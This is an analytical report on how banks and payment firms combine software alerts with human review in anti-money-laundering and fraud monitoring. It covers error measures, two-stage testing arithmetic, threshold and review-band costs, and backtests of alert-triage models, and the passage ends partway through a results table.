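# Human review of machine alerts in transaction monitoring: false positives, false negatives and workload

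## How machine alerts and human review fit together

Banks and payment firms use transaction monitoring to look for crime in the payments they handle. Most do this in two stages. First, software applies rules or a statistical model to every transaction and flags a small share. Each flagged transaction, account or customer is called an alert. Then reviewers, also called analysts or investigators, assess the alerts and either close them or act on them.

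Machines screen payments and people review the alerts because paying people to read every payment would cost too much. Rules simple enough to run on every payment, however, flag many innocent ones. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey of 19 US banks by their trade association, the Bank Policy Institute, counted about 16 million alerts in one year and over 14,000 staff working on anti-money-laundering compliance.

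Transaction monitoring includes anti-money-laundering monitoring, which looks for customers who move the proceeds of crime, and payment fraud monitoring, which looks for payments that a thief or swindler has set up. The two systems look similar, but they run at very different speeds, and firms learn about the systems' mistakes in very different ways.

### From a bank transaction to a report

*Scalable Graph Learning for Anti-Money Laundering* (Weber, Pareja and colleagues, 2018) gives a made-up example of how an alert is handled. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so criminals split large sums into smaller ones, and banks write rules to flag transactions just under that amount. A transaction of $9,500 triggers such a rule. The first reviewer opens the customer's profile and finds that the account belongs to a US senator, has received money from the Bahamas, and shows a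 $4,000 credit from a company the reviewer can't find in a quick web search. The reviewer escalates the alert to a more senior investigator at headquarters, who investigates further and decides with the compliance team whether to suspend the account and whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), the form a firm uses to report its suspicions to the authorities. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that real cases are much less obvious.

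*Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020), from FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that receives suspicious activity reports, divides the work into six stages: running the monitoring system, reviewing alerts, building cases from the alerts that aren't dismissed, deciding the cases, documenting decisions not to report, and filing reports. FinCEN estimated that deciding an average new case takes 20 minutes and writing up a decision not to file takes 25. Banks may now stop doing these write-ups, because October 2025 guidance quoted in NYU's *The Federal Financial Institution Regulators’ New Guidance on Filing Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025) does not require them to document a decision not to file. Skipping the write-up saves time, but it could leave no record for anyone who needs to check those decisions later.

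A US bank has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. According to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual for US bank examiners, that period starts only once a review has concluded that the activity is suspicious. An alert alone isn't enough, because an inheritance or a house sale can also trigger one. BloombergQuint's *The World Is Losing the Money Laundering Fight* reports that in a leaked set of reports that journalists examined, the median filing came 166 days after the suspicious activity began. The leak wasn't a random sample, and it covered a period when many of the banks were already in trouble. Still, the money has usually been moved by the time a bank files, and BuzzFeed News reported that banks remain free to process the transactions they flag.

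### From a card payment to a decision

Payment fraud systems have to approve or refuse a payment before the money moves. Suppose someone orders a $600 phone from an online shop. A model compares the order with the card's history, the device and the delivery address, and produces a score from 0 to 100 in well under a second. The firm has set the system to approve payments that score below 30 and refuse those that score above 90. Payments in between fall in the review band and go to a person, who has perhaps a few hours before the shop wants to ship the parcel. The reviewer looks at the order, maybe rings the customer, and approves or refuses the payment. At a shop till there is no time for this review, so the system approves or refuses the payment alone and people look at the account afterwards.

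Errors in fraud detection and money laundering detection hurt different people. If a fraud system lets a fraudulent payment through, the cardholder, the shop or the bank loses money. If it refuses a legitimate one, the customer goes without the purchase and the shop loses a sale. Jensen and Iosifidis (2023) point out in *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* that money laundering has no direct victim, so it can go unnoticed for longer than card fraud. When a system misses laundering, the harm falls on people far from the bank, such as the victims of the crime that produced the money.

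A customer whom the bank wrongly reports may never find out, because the bank must keep the report secret, but the customer may notice a closed account. ABA Banking Journal cites an estimate by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of the US Congress, that 80% of banks in communities along the Southwest border had closed accounts over money-laundering concerns. Weber and colleagues argue that this harms poor people, immigrants and refugees most.

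For measuring errors, the main difference between fraud and money laundering is how the firm learns what really happened. In fraud, a cardholder sees an unfamiliar purchase on a statement and disputes it, so the firm learns of the fraud some weeks after the purchase, a wait called the verification delay. Outcomes are missing for payments the system refused, since nobody can dispute those, but the record still contains many real outcomes. In money laundering, the bank usually has only its own reviewer's decision, and it lacks even that for transactions that never raised an alert. Statisticians call this problem selective labels, meaning that outcomes exist only for the cases somebody looked at.

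### Choices in the design

A firm has to decide what the machine may do with an alert after raising it. Eddin, Bono and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs*, describe a triage model that scores the alerts a bank's rules have already produced. The bank can use the scores to put the highest-scoring alerts first in the queue, or to close low-scoring alerts automatically, with no human decision. If reviewers never reach the bottom of the queue, ranking has much the same effect as automatic closure, because no one reviews the alerts left there.

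Eddin and colleagues say the triage model doesn't reduce explainability, because every alert still comes from a readable rule. The rule explains why an alert exists but not why the model closed it, which an examiner would probably care about more. A triage model also can't recover anything the rules missed. Banks are still keen on software that scores or closes alerts. In a survey of mostly European operations by the consultancy EY (2018), more than two thirds of respondents had invested in it or planned to.

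Showing reviewers the machine's score gives them information they might not have worked out alone, but they may also rely on it and stop investigating. Hiding the score keeps their judgement more independent but leaves them with less information.

Where the firm puts a second check determines which mistakes it can fix:

- A second look at escalated alerts can only remove false positives from the review stage. It can't bring back a crime that the first reviewer dismissed.
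- A second look at closed alerts can bring it back, but closed alerts are most of the pile.
- A check on a sample is cheap and gives an estimate of the error rate, while leaving most of the individual errors where they are.

After the initial review, banks mostly put their effort into escalated alerts. In EY's survey, 67% of investigators did initial reviews, 22% did more detailed second-level investigations, and 4% did quality assurance. FinCEN likewise describes supervisors checking all or a sample of filings against their supporting documents.

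None of this detects crime that raised no alert. To look for such crime, many banks in EY's survey used "below the line" testing, in which they investigate a sample of activity just under the alert thresholds. A randomised audit samples from everything the machine would have decided alone, which matters because a competent launderer has no reason to stay near a threshold.

### Four error measures

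Suppose a bank monitors 100,000 accounts, and suppose (unrealistically) that someone knows which ones are illicit. The first stage might do this:

| | Illicit | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 150 | 2,850 | 3,000 |
| No alert | 50 | 96,950 | 97,000 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

The 2,850 legitimate accounts with an alert are false positives at the first stage, and the 50 illicit accounts without one are false negatives. Four measures follow from the counts:

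- **Prevalence** is the share of all cases that are illicit: 200 out of 100,000, or 0.2%.
- **Sensitivity**, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of illicit cases that the stage catches: 150 out of 200, or 75%.
- **The false positive rate** is the share of legitimate cases that the stage wrongly flags: 2,850 out of 99,800, or 2.9%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are truly illicit: 150 out of 3,000, or 5%.

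Accuracy, the share of all cases the stage gets right, is close to useless here, and Jensen and Iosifidis strongly advise against using it. This first stage is 97.1% accurate, but flagging nobody would be 99.8% accurate.

Each measure can also be calculated for the review stage, starting from the 3,000 alerts. If a reviewer wrongly escalates 285 of the 2,850 legitimate alerts, the false positive rate at that stage is 10%. A rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which stage it describes.

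Precision also depends heavily on prevalence. If only 20 accounts were illicit instead of 200, with the same sensitivity and false positive rate, the bank would get about 2,870 alerts, of which 15 would be for illicit accounts. The share of false alerts would rise from 95% to 99.5%, even though the software is no worse.

### Where the 95% figure comes from

Articles about money-laundering alerts commonly say that 95% or more of the alerts are false positives. Retail Banker International correctly gives this figure as an estimated percentage of alerts, which makes it one minus precision. People often mislabel it the false positive rate, but a false positive rate of 95% would mean that the bank flags 95 of every 100 honest customers. In the table above, 95% of alerts are false and the false positive rate is 2.9%.

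Researchers mix up the terms too. Eddin and colleagues report "false positives rates" of 95–98% for rule-based systems, meaning the share of alerts that are false. Later in the paper, they tune their triage model to a false positive rate of 20%, meaning that the model leaves 20% of the alerts on legitimate activity for reviewers.

The origin of the number is unclear. Eddin and colleagues took their range from a 2021 publication by Lannoo and Parlour. Jensen and Iosifidis, who write that over 98% of alarms "can be" false, cite a 2019 article from the consultancy McKinsey. Neither paper describes the underlying data. Thomson Reuters Regulatory Intelligence's article *Anti-money laundering controls failing to detect terrorists, cartels, and sanctioned states* (2018) may be an early source, but the link is uncertain. Weber and colleagues cite another possible source, a 2018 Reuters survey of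 executives at 2,373 large organisations, which estimated that 5% of reviewed transactions end in a report. That implies that 95% do not, but the figure is based on executives' estimates rather than a count of alerts.

Actual counts give a similar rate. The 19 banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey filed over 640,000 reports from their 16 million alerts, or about 4%. FinCEN notes that the alerts covered only money laundering while the reports also covered fraud, so the ratio overstates the yield. However, one report can cover several cases, which has the opposite effect.

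The share of alerts that end in a report varies widely between banks. In EY's survey it averaged 14% in retail banking, 6% in corporate banking, 1% in wealth management and 0.2% in financial markets. At one US community bank that GAO studied, about 7,000 alerts in 2018 led to 60 investigations and nine reports, or roughly 0.1%. A 95% false positive rate is therefore a tolerable approximation for a big US bank, but EY's retail banks did better and their markets desks did much worse. EY concluded that monitoring in corporate banking and markets was largely ineffective. That may well be right, but these percentages can't establish it, since a markets desk with very few launderers among its clients would have low precision even with good software.

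The term "false positive" also covers different kinds of alert. In corporate banking, EY's respondents attributed 15% of alerts to data errors and judged another 10% worth investigating even though no report followed. The alerts in that second group hardly count as false positives.

### A report is a suspicion

In all these counts, an alert is a true positive if it leads to a filed report. But a US bank must report activity (generally from $5,000 up) if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money is illicit. FFIEC says banks need not confirm the underlying crime, and calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment". The Bank Policy Institute says the reports "are not reflections of guilt". In most money-laundering data, a "true positive" is therefore an alert that a reviewer agreed with.

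Reviewers also have reasons to agree with alerts too often. Weber and colleagues argue that banks over-report because they face penalties for missing something, while an unnecessary report has little downside. A lawyer at the US firm Adams & Reese writes that many reports concerned conduct that was "unusual but otherwise lawful".

Better evidence would have to come from the police, but banks receive little of it. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* found that the authorities did not regularly provide feedback. According to Bloomberg Law's *Making SARs More Effective*, people instead judge reports mainly when they are filed, by whether the writing is clear and the correct boxes are ticked.

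Two statistics on police use of bank reports are compatible because they measure different things. Among banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports drew a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. This is a share of reports, so it is only loosely comparable to precision. According to ABA Banking Journal, more than 87% of the investigations that the US tax authority's criminal branch recommended for prosecution had a related filing. That is a share of investigations, which makes it similar to sensitivity, a share of illicit cases. It also counts the routine cash reports that banks file by the million.

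A lack of follow-up also doesn't prove that a report was wrong. Sources told BuzzFeed News that most reports are never read, while GAO cites a 2019 FinCEN figure that agencies had reviewed at least 60% of them. Whichever is right, an officer opening a file doesn't establish whether the customer laundered money.

This matters whenever someone trains or scores a model on past filing decisions. In *More SARs, not better ones*, Butler expects AI agents to increase filings dramatically. If they do, the share of alerts that end in a report could rise, and measured precision with it, even if the alerts include no more launderers than before.

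## What probability theory says about adding a second stage

Banks rarely learn the truth about their alerts, but the arithmetic of a two-stage system is easiest to follow for an imaginary bank that does. At this bank a case counts as caught only if the software flags it and a reviewer then escalates it. The chance that both happen to an illicit case is:

P(flag and escalate | illicit) = P(flag | illicit) × P(escalate | flag, illicit)

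The vertical bar means "given that". P(flag | illicit) is the sensitivity of the first stage, and P(escalate | flag, illicit) is the reviewers' sensitivity on the illicit cases that reach them. The same rule, which statisticians call the serial rule, applies to false positives:

P(flag and escalate | legitimate) = P(flag | legitimate) × P(escalate | flag, legitimate)

Both lines hold however good or bad the reviewers are. Since no probability is greater than one, multiplying the first stage's rate by the reviewers' rate can only lower it or leave it unchanged. So reviewing alerts can remove the first stage's false positives, but it cannot recover a crime that the first stage missed.

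Most of the literature on two-stage testing is medical. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* describes the usual order, as in HIV testing, where everyone takes a highly sensitive test and those who test positive then take a highly specific one. The second test, which corresponds to the human reviewer in a bank, can be expensive because few people need it. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, warn that an insensitive first test harms the whole sequence however good the second test is, because patients missed by the first test never take the second.

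### A million transactions

Suppose the bank processes 1,000,000 transactions, of which 1,000 are illicit. Its software has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%, so it flags 800 illicit transactions and 19,980 legitimate ones, a total of 20,780 alerts. The reviewers escalate 75% of the illicit transactions they see and 5% of the legitimate ones. (These rates are invented. Measured rates are available from experiments with professional fraud analysts.) The reviewers therefore escalate 600 illicit transactions and 999 legitimate ones, and close the other 19,181 alerts.

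The table compares this with two alternatives: acting on every alert without review, and having people review every transaction with the same accuracy.

| | Software alone | Reviewers alone | Software, then reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit transactions caught | 800 | 750 | 600 |
| False negatives | 200 | 250 | 400 |
| False positives | 19,980 | 49,950 | 999 |
| Precision | 3.8% | 1.5% | 37.5% |
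| Transactions reviewed | 0 | 1,000,000 | 20,780 |
| Hours at 10 minutes each | 0 | 166,667 | 3,463 |

The two-stage system catches fewer criminals than either stage would alone. Its sensitivity is 60%, and adding the reviewers doubled the false negatives from 200 to 400. But the reviewers also removed 95% of the software's false positives. That usually justifies the additional false negatives, since no bank could block or report 19,980 innocent customers to catch 800 guilty ones.

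The main reason to screen transactions with software before human review is to save reviewers' time. Reviewing every transaction would take about 93 people a full year, while reviewing only the alerts takes two. Screening also leaves reviewers fewer legitimate transactions to flag by mistake. At a 5% false positive rate, they would wrongly flag 49,950 of the 999,000 legitimate transactions if they reviewed everything, but only 999 of the 19,980 that trigger alerts.

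### Lowering the threshold

If the bank thinks missing 200 illicit transactions at the first stage is too many, it can lower the software's threshold. Suppose this raises the first stage's sensitivity to 90% and its false positive rate to 5%. The software now produces 50,850 alerts. If the reviewers stay as accurate as before, the system catches 675 illicit transactions instead of 600.

Those 75 extra catches take an average of 67 hours of review each, compared with under six hours for each of the first 600. The 30,070 additional alerts take 5,012 hours to review and contain only 100 illicit transactions, or one in 301, compared with one in 26 among the original alerts.

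The reviewers may also become less accurate. If the bank hires nobody, their workload more than doubles, and each alert gets about four minutes instead of ten. If their sensitivity falls below 66.7% (600 ÷ 900), a drop of just over eight percentage points, the system catches less than it did before the change, even though its first stage is more sensitive. Alerts that expire in a queue before anyone opens them also lower the reviewers' sensitivity.

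The other way to find what the software missed is to review some transactions it didn't flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for US food benefits, where an AI system flags cases with possible payment errors. When the AI detected fewer errors than in the main simulation, 17 jurisdictions met their target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 met it by also continuing ordinary review of the rest. When the AI detected every error it could in principle detect, the numbers were 21 and 27. The combined design depended more on reviewers correcting the flagged errors, because flagged cases got no ordinary review afterwards.

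Ordinary review works for food benefits because errors there are common. In the million-transaction example, only one unflagged transaction in about 4,900 is illicit, so a reviewer picking at random would work for about 816 hours before seeing one. A randomised audit of unflagged transactions would catch very few criminals, but it is still worth doing to estimate how much the software misses.

### Where to put a second check

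Of the 400 false negatives in the two-stage system, 200 never raised an alert and 200 are among the alerts that reviewers closed. Only a second check on closed alerts can recover any of the latter group. If the second reviewer is as accurate as the first and makes mistakes independently, checking closed or escalated alerts has these results:

| | No second check | Check closed alerts | Check escalated alerts |
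|---|---|---|---|
| Extra reviews | 0 | 19,181 | 1,599 |
| Extra hours | 0 | 3,197 | 267 |
| Illicit transactions caught | 600 | 750 | 450 |
| False negatives, whole system | 400 | 250 | 550 |
| False positives, whole system | 999 | 1,948 | 50 |

When a second reviewer checks closed alerts, one reviewer's suspicion is enough to escalate an alert. Fanshawe and colleagues call this rule "believe the positive". It reduces false negatives but nearly doubles false positives. When the second reviewer checks escalated alerts instead, both reviewers must find an alert suspicious ("believe the negative"). This cuts false positives by 95% but misses another 150 criminals.

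Checking escalated alerts takes a twelfth of the work of checking dismissed ones, which is probably one reason banks put more effort into it. But of the two checks, only this one makes the system miss more crime. Whether a "four eyes" rule for escalations makes a bank safer therefore depends on whether the bank is more concerned about false positives or false negatives.

Checking closed alerts takes 21 hours per additional crime found, compared with 67 for lowering the threshold, so it also looks like a better use of time. But it can't raise the total above the 800 crimes that the software flagged, and the 21-hour figure depends heavily on the assumption that the two reviewers make their mistakes independently.

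### When both stages make the same mistakes

Independence here means that, once you know whether a transaction is illicit, learning that one stage got it wrong gives you no information about whether the other did. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* notes that researchers often assume independence because it simplifies the mathematics and because test manufacturers don't usually report how tests depend on each other. The assumption is hard to believe in transaction monitoring. A launderer who disguises payments as rent may fool the software and the reviewer for the same reason, and an honest scrap-metal dealer with a lot of cash looks odd to both.

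The serial rule itself survives this, because it uses the reviewers' accuracy on flagged cases. The trouble starts when someone measures reviewers on a general sample of transactions and plugs those rates into the formula. The correct version then needs an extra term, as in *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, which evaluates tests for a disease of sheep:

Combined sensitivity = Se₁ × Se₂ + covariance

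Se₁ and Se₂ are the two stages' sensitivities, each measured on all illicit cases. The covariance is ρ × √[Se₁(1 − Se₁)Se₂(1 − Se₂)], where ρ is the correlation between the two stages' decisions on illicit cases. The false positive rates combine in the same way, using the correlation between the two stages' decisions on legitimate cases.

Suppose the reviewers' 75% detection rate and 5% false positive rate came from a general sample, and that both correlations are only 0.1. The system then catches 617 illicit transactions instead of 600, but false positives rise from 999 to 4,047. With correlations of 0.5, it catches 687 and wrongly escalates 16,240, so the reviewers remove less than a fifth of the software's false positives.

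The effect is so lopsided because the software flags only the most unusual 2% of legitimate transactions. A reviewer who is wrong about 5% of all legitimate transactions could easily be wrong about 20% of these, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.1. A bank therefore has to test its reviewers on alerts to find out what they contribute.

Correlation between reviewers also weakens second checks. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests tend to agree, the second is more sensitive among people who tested positive on the first and less sensitive among those who tested negative. In transaction monitoring, a closed alert is equivalent to a negative first test. If two equally accurate reviewers have a correlation of ρ on flagged illicit transactions, a second check of closed alerts recovers 150 × (1 − ρ) illicit transactions in the example. At ρ = 0.5,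 that is 75 instead of 150, and the review time for each one recovered doubles to 43 hours. With the same correlation on legitimate alerts, a second check of escalated alerts removes about 475 false positives instead of 949, though it also loses only 75 illicit transactions instead of 150.

Fanshawe and colleagues give a real example of the independence assumption failing badly. In their study, 1,309 patients with symptoms took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test caught nine of the ten cancers. Counting a patient as positive if either test was positive still caught 90.0%, because the second test missed the same cancer as the first. If errors were independent, the expected figure would have been 99.0%. The second test also added 48 false positives among the patients without cancer. Ten cancers are too few to put much weight on the 90.0%, but the correlation of 0.48 between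 the two test results among the 1,299 patients without cancer is better supported.

Repeating a stool test is more like asking the same reviewer twice than asking two reviewers. A second reviewer who reads the first one's explanation and then approves the decision is likely to make very similar mistakes, but the mistakes might be less correlated if the second reviewer has different training or can't see the first one's notes.

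### Cost thresholds for the review band

A firm can calculate the edges of its review band from the cost of each choice. Let *p* be the probability that the payment is fraudulent, *M* the cost of a miss, *B* the cost of a false block and *R* the cost of a review. On average, approving the payment costs *pM* and blocking it costs (1 − *p*)*B*. If reviewers never make mistakes, reviewing the payment costs *R* whether or not it is fraudulent.

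A review is cheaper than approval when *R* < *pM*, and cheaper than refusal when *R* < (1 − *p*)*B*. Rearranging the two conditions gives the edges of the review band:

*R*/*M* < *p* < 1 − *R*/*B*

In the earlier example of an order for a $600 phone, suppose a miss costs the shop $600, refusing an honest customer costs $60 in lost profit and goodwill, and a review costs $5. The shop should then send the order to a person if the probability of fraud is between 0.8% and 92%.

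Reviewers do make mistakes, though. If they catch a share *s* of frauds and wrongly block a share *f* of legitimate payments, a review costs *R* + *p*(1 − *s*)*M* + (1 − *p*)*fB*. Making the same two comparisons gives:

- Lower threshold: (*R* + *fB*) ÷ (*sM* + *fB*)
- Upper threshold: [(1 − *f*)*B* − *R*] ÷ [(1 − *f*)*B* + (1 − *s*)*M*]

With the reviewers from the earlier example (*s* = 75%, *f* = 5%), the band runs from 1.8% to 25%. The lower threshold has risen by one percentage point, and the upper one has fallen from 92% to 25% because a reviewer who approves a quarter of frauds costs the shop an average of $150 for every fraudulent order reviewed. Refusing an order with a 40% chance of fraud is therefore cheaper than reviewing it, even though the customer is more likely honest than not. This saves the shop money at the customer's expense, since the calculation includes the customer's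 inconvenience only to the extent that it costs the shop money.

The band disappears if a review costs more than (*s* − *f*) × *MB* ÷ (*M* + *B*), which is about $38 here. Halving the gap between the reviewers' sensitivity and their false positive rate would halve that limit.

These formulas require actual probabilities, and a fraud score of 30 out of 100 doesn't necessarily mean a 30% chance of fraud. The firm first has to check how often payments with each score turn out to be fraudulent. The formulas also assume that reviewers are equally accurate throughout the band, although the payments in the middle may well be the hardest. Finally, the formulas don't account for capacity. If the band holds more payments than the staff can handle, the firm can raise *R* until the queue fits, which narrows the band from both sides.

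Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, instead fix the number of reviews and look for the two thresholds that give the most correct decisions, assuming accurate probabilities and perfect reviewers. If every mistake counts equally, reviewing a payment is worth the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, so people should review the payments with *p* closest to 50%. This no longer holds when mistakes have different costs. For the phone shop, a perfect review is worth most when *p* is *B* ÷ (*M* + *B*), or about 9%. Muric and Minton mention weighting by cost but leave it for later work.

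Under their formula, the number of true positives can't depend on the upper threshold, because a fraud above the lower threshold counts as caught whether the software blocks it or a perfect reviewer does. They report that the number hardly responds to the upper threshold in their simulations, but they attribute this to the distribution of scores. A firm that tuned its review band on caught fraud alone would have no reason to protect honest customers from automatic refusal.

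Costs are especially hard to estimate in money laundering, where most of the harm falls outside the bank. Guéneau, Celisse and Delange (2025) instead base their thresholds on acceptable error shares in *Representation learning with a transformer by contrastive learning for money laundering detection*. The lower threshold limits the share of launderers among cleared accounts, and the upper threshold limits the share of innocent accounts among those classified as laundering. They tested the method on anonymised company accounts, about 5% of which were labelled as laundering.

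Clearing innocent accounts looked much easier than identifying launderers. With up to 3% errors allowed among the cleared accounts, the best model cleared 97% of the innocent ones. At the upper threshold, it found only 23% of launderers even with 40% errors allowed, and practically none with 10% allowed.

When launderers are rare, a model can clear most of them even if they make up only a small share of the accounts it clears. The model cleared roughly 2,190 accounts, and the 3% that belonged to launderers came to about 66, more than half of the 116 launderers in the test. With a 1% limit, it cleared 59% of innocent accounts and missed about 13 launderers, which seems a much better trade-off. Both counts of missed launderers are probably too low, because Guéneau and colleagues counted every unflagged account as innocent.

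### The best threshold depends on the reviewers

People also review automatic alarms in factories, cockpits and power-plant control rooms. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) models this review using signal detection theory, in which a monitor receives a noisy measurement and raises an alarm if the measurement exceeds a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more detections but also more false alarms. In the model, the machine and the human each receive a noisy measurement of the same process, and the noise in the two measurements is partly correlated. After an alarm, the human can examine the data and confirm or reject the machine's decision.

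Designers usually choose the alarm level that gives the machine alone the best mix of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods show that this level isn't best for the machine and human together. They find that combined performance depends heavily on how the human's monitoring strategy interacts with the alarm level, and that designers could improve it a lot by considering the human's workload when they set the level.

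The best threshold for the same software can depend on the reviewers. Suppose that, for the million-transaction bank, missing one crime is as bad as 100 false positives. If the software acts alone, the higher threshold is better, because lowering it adds about 300 false positives for each extra crime caught. If reviewers check the alerts, lowering it adds only 20, so lowering it is worthwhile provided that the 401 extra reviews per extra crime caught are less of a burden than the remaining 80 false positives would be. But if the extra alerts reduce the reviewers' sensitivity to below 66.7%, the higher threshold is better again.

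*Dual-Task Performance Consequences* (2007) reports that designers typically set alarm thresholds too low because they assume misses are worse than false alarms. Banks have the same reason to set thresholds low. The paper also reports that operators who get too many false alarms may begin to ignore the machine.

Raising the threshold also leaves false matches that are more convincing to human reviewers. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) found this in a face recognition experiment, reported in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*. They took pairs of photos of different people that commercial software would wrongly match, and asked 801 untrained volunteers whether each pair showed the same person. The volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the pairs that got past only a lenient threshold, and 21% of those that got past a strict one. The strict threshold still produces fewer total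 errors, because it cuts the software's false matches about a hundredfold while the reviewers' error rate increases by a factor of about 2.5.

The reviewers' false positive rate also varied nearly twofold among four algorithms of similar accuracy. The percentages won't apply to transaction monitoring, because the volunteers were amateurs who never saw the software's verdict and were judging faces rather than bank accounts. But the experiment makes it risky to assume, as in the million-transaction example, that reviewers keep the same 5% false positive rate when the threshold moves.

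Sorkin and Woods don't give a bank a threshold to use. Their model describes an operator watching a process, while a bank has teams working through a backlog, often days later. To apply the result, a bank would have to know how its own reviewers' accuracy changes as the number of alerts grows.

### Takáts's "crying wolf" model

Penalties can distort reviewers' decisions as much as workload does. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, presented the first formal model of money-laundering enforcement, in which a bank that fears fines reports so much that its reports become useless. The model follows a single transaction:

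1. The transaction is laundering with probability α, which is below one half.
2. The bank can pay *m* to monitor it. If it does, it gets a "high" or "low" signal of suspicion that is right with probability δ.
3. The bank can then pay *c* to file a report.
4. The government sees only whether there is a report, and decides how hard to investigate.
5. If the government proves laundering that the bank didn't report, the bank pays a fine *F*. An unnecessary report carries no fine.

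A bank that sees a low signal compares the cost of reporting, *c*, with the fine it can expect if it doesn't report. Let β₀ be the probability that a transaction with a low signal is laundering, and *I*₀ the probability that the government discovers the truth about an unreported transaction. The bank will report even this transaction if the fine *F* is greater than *c* ÷ (β₀*I*₀), so that is the highest useful fine. The lowest useful fine, which just makes monitoring worthwhile, is (*qc* + *m*) ÷ (αδ*I*₀), where *q* is the probability of a high signal.

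Suppose, using invented numbers, that one transaction in ten is laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. Half of the transactions with a high signal are then laundering, compared with 1.2% of those with a low signal. If a report costs $100, monitoring costs $50 per transaction and the government uncovers 1% of unreported laundering, a fine between about $76,000 and $820,000 leads the bank to monitor transactions and report only those with a high signal. The government's best response is to concentrate on the reported transactions, and it successfully prosecutes 37% of laundering.

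In the model, the bank reports every transaction when the fine is above $820,000. The government can then no longer tell the transactions apart, and the share of laundering it prosecutes drops to 8%. Fines this high are worse than no fines, because the government would prosecute the same share if the bank didn't monitor at all, and society would save the cost of the monitoring and the reports.

Takáts draws some unusual recommendations from this, such as lowering fines. Another is to charge banks a fee for each report, since cheap reports encourage over-reporting. If monitoring is expensive enough compared with reporting (above $720 in the example), no fine can make the bank both monitor and report selectively. Takáts adds that technology could cause over-reporting by making reports cheaper to produce, which fits Butler's forecast about AI agents. Fines should also fall as laundering becomes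 more harmful, because the government will investigate more by itself and the same fine will put more pressure on the bank.

The evidence that banks behave like this is mixed. Takáts points out that US fines rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001 and that banks filed more and more reports, while money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then fell. This pattern fits the model, but prosecutors' priorities also changed after the attacks of September 2001, and the number of prosecutions is a rough measure of how informative reports are.

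Italian data suggest, by contrast, that moderate pressure can improve reporting. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared how banks' reporting changed after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities took some action afterwards, and the increase wasn't limited to low-quality reports. This is consistent with Takáts, whose model also has a range in which more pressure improves reporting, and suggests that the Italian banks hadn't yet reached the point where more pressure does harm. Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?*, present a model in which rules that make reports more accurate can also weaken the deterrence of crime.

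The model's result depends mostly on the assumption that a report is a yes with no further detail. Real reports include a written explanation, names and amounts, and police can search them. If investigators can sort strong reports from weak ones, extra reports do much less damage than they do in the model. The model also has the bank switch suddenly from selective reporting to reporting everything because it allows only two signals. With many degrees of suspicion, the bank would presumably lower its standard gradually.

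Reviewers inside a bank can face the same incentives. They may get into trouble for closing an alert that turns out to be laundering, but seldom for escalating a false one. If the reviewers in the million-transaction example protected themselves by escalating everything, their sensitivity would be 100%, but the system would catch 800 criminals and pass on 19,980 false positives, the same as the software alone.

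## Tests of alert-ranking models on past bank data

A bank that wants a triage model usually has years of old alerts and a record of what its reviewers decided about each one. Researchers can use this record to estimate how much work a model would have saved, and how many reports it would have cost, without touching the live queue. The test has four steps:

1. Put the old alerts in order of date and label each one by whether it ended in a suspicious activity report.
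2. Train the model on the earlier alerts.
3. Use the model to score the later alerts.
4. Choose a cut-off score, pretend that the bank closed every alert below it, and count the false alerts and the reports that disappear.

The data has to be split into training and test sets by date. With a random split, the model would learn from alerts that came after the ones it scores, which no bank could do in practice.

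In these tests, a true case is an alert that reviewers reported. Sensitivity is the share of reported alerts that the model keeps, and the false positive rate is the share of unreported alerts that it keeps.

### Half a million alerted transfers

Eddin and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2021. They used about half a million transfers, between 400,000 accounts, that an unnamed bank's rules had flagged over roughly a year. They trained models on the oldest 60% of the data, used the next 10% to choose between them, and tested on the most recent 30%. Each case was one account on one day, and it counted as suspicious if any of its transfers that day had ended up in a report. Under 3% of the alerted accounts were suspicious.

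This method marks both the sender and the receiver of a reported transfer as suspicious, although one of them may have done nothing wrong. Lim, Tae and colleagues (2026), in *TRACK*, label accounts in much the same way and warn that the label doesn't establish that both account holders are at fault.

Eddin and colleagues trained 50 models and compared how many suspicious accounts each kept when it kept only 20% of the false alerts. The best model kept close to 80% of the suspicious accounts. It used gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before. Its inputs included about 100 summaries of an account's payment history, such as the total sent in the past week.

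They then added information about the network of accounts. Degree features count the accounts that an account has sent money to or received money from, and make the same count for its counterparties. These features raised sensitivity by 11.6 percentage points. Another set measures links to known suspects using random walks. The software starts at an account and follows transfers at random until it reaches either an account that reviewers have already found suspicious or a dead end. It does this 50 times and records how long the walks were and how many reached a suspicious account. The random-walk features raised sensitivity by 13.4 points, and the two sets together raised it by 15.5.

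To see what this means for a bank, suppose that it has 100,000 alerts and that 3,000 of them are true cases, which is slightly more than in the study. At a false positive rate of 20%, every version of the model closes 77,600 of the 97,000 false alerts. The versions differ in how many true cases they close as well:

| Model inputs | Sensitivity | True cases kept | True cases lost | Alerts left to review |
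|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 80% | 2,400 | 600 | 21,800 |
| Payment history and random walks, verdicts seven days late | 86.4% | 2,592 | 408 | 21,992 |
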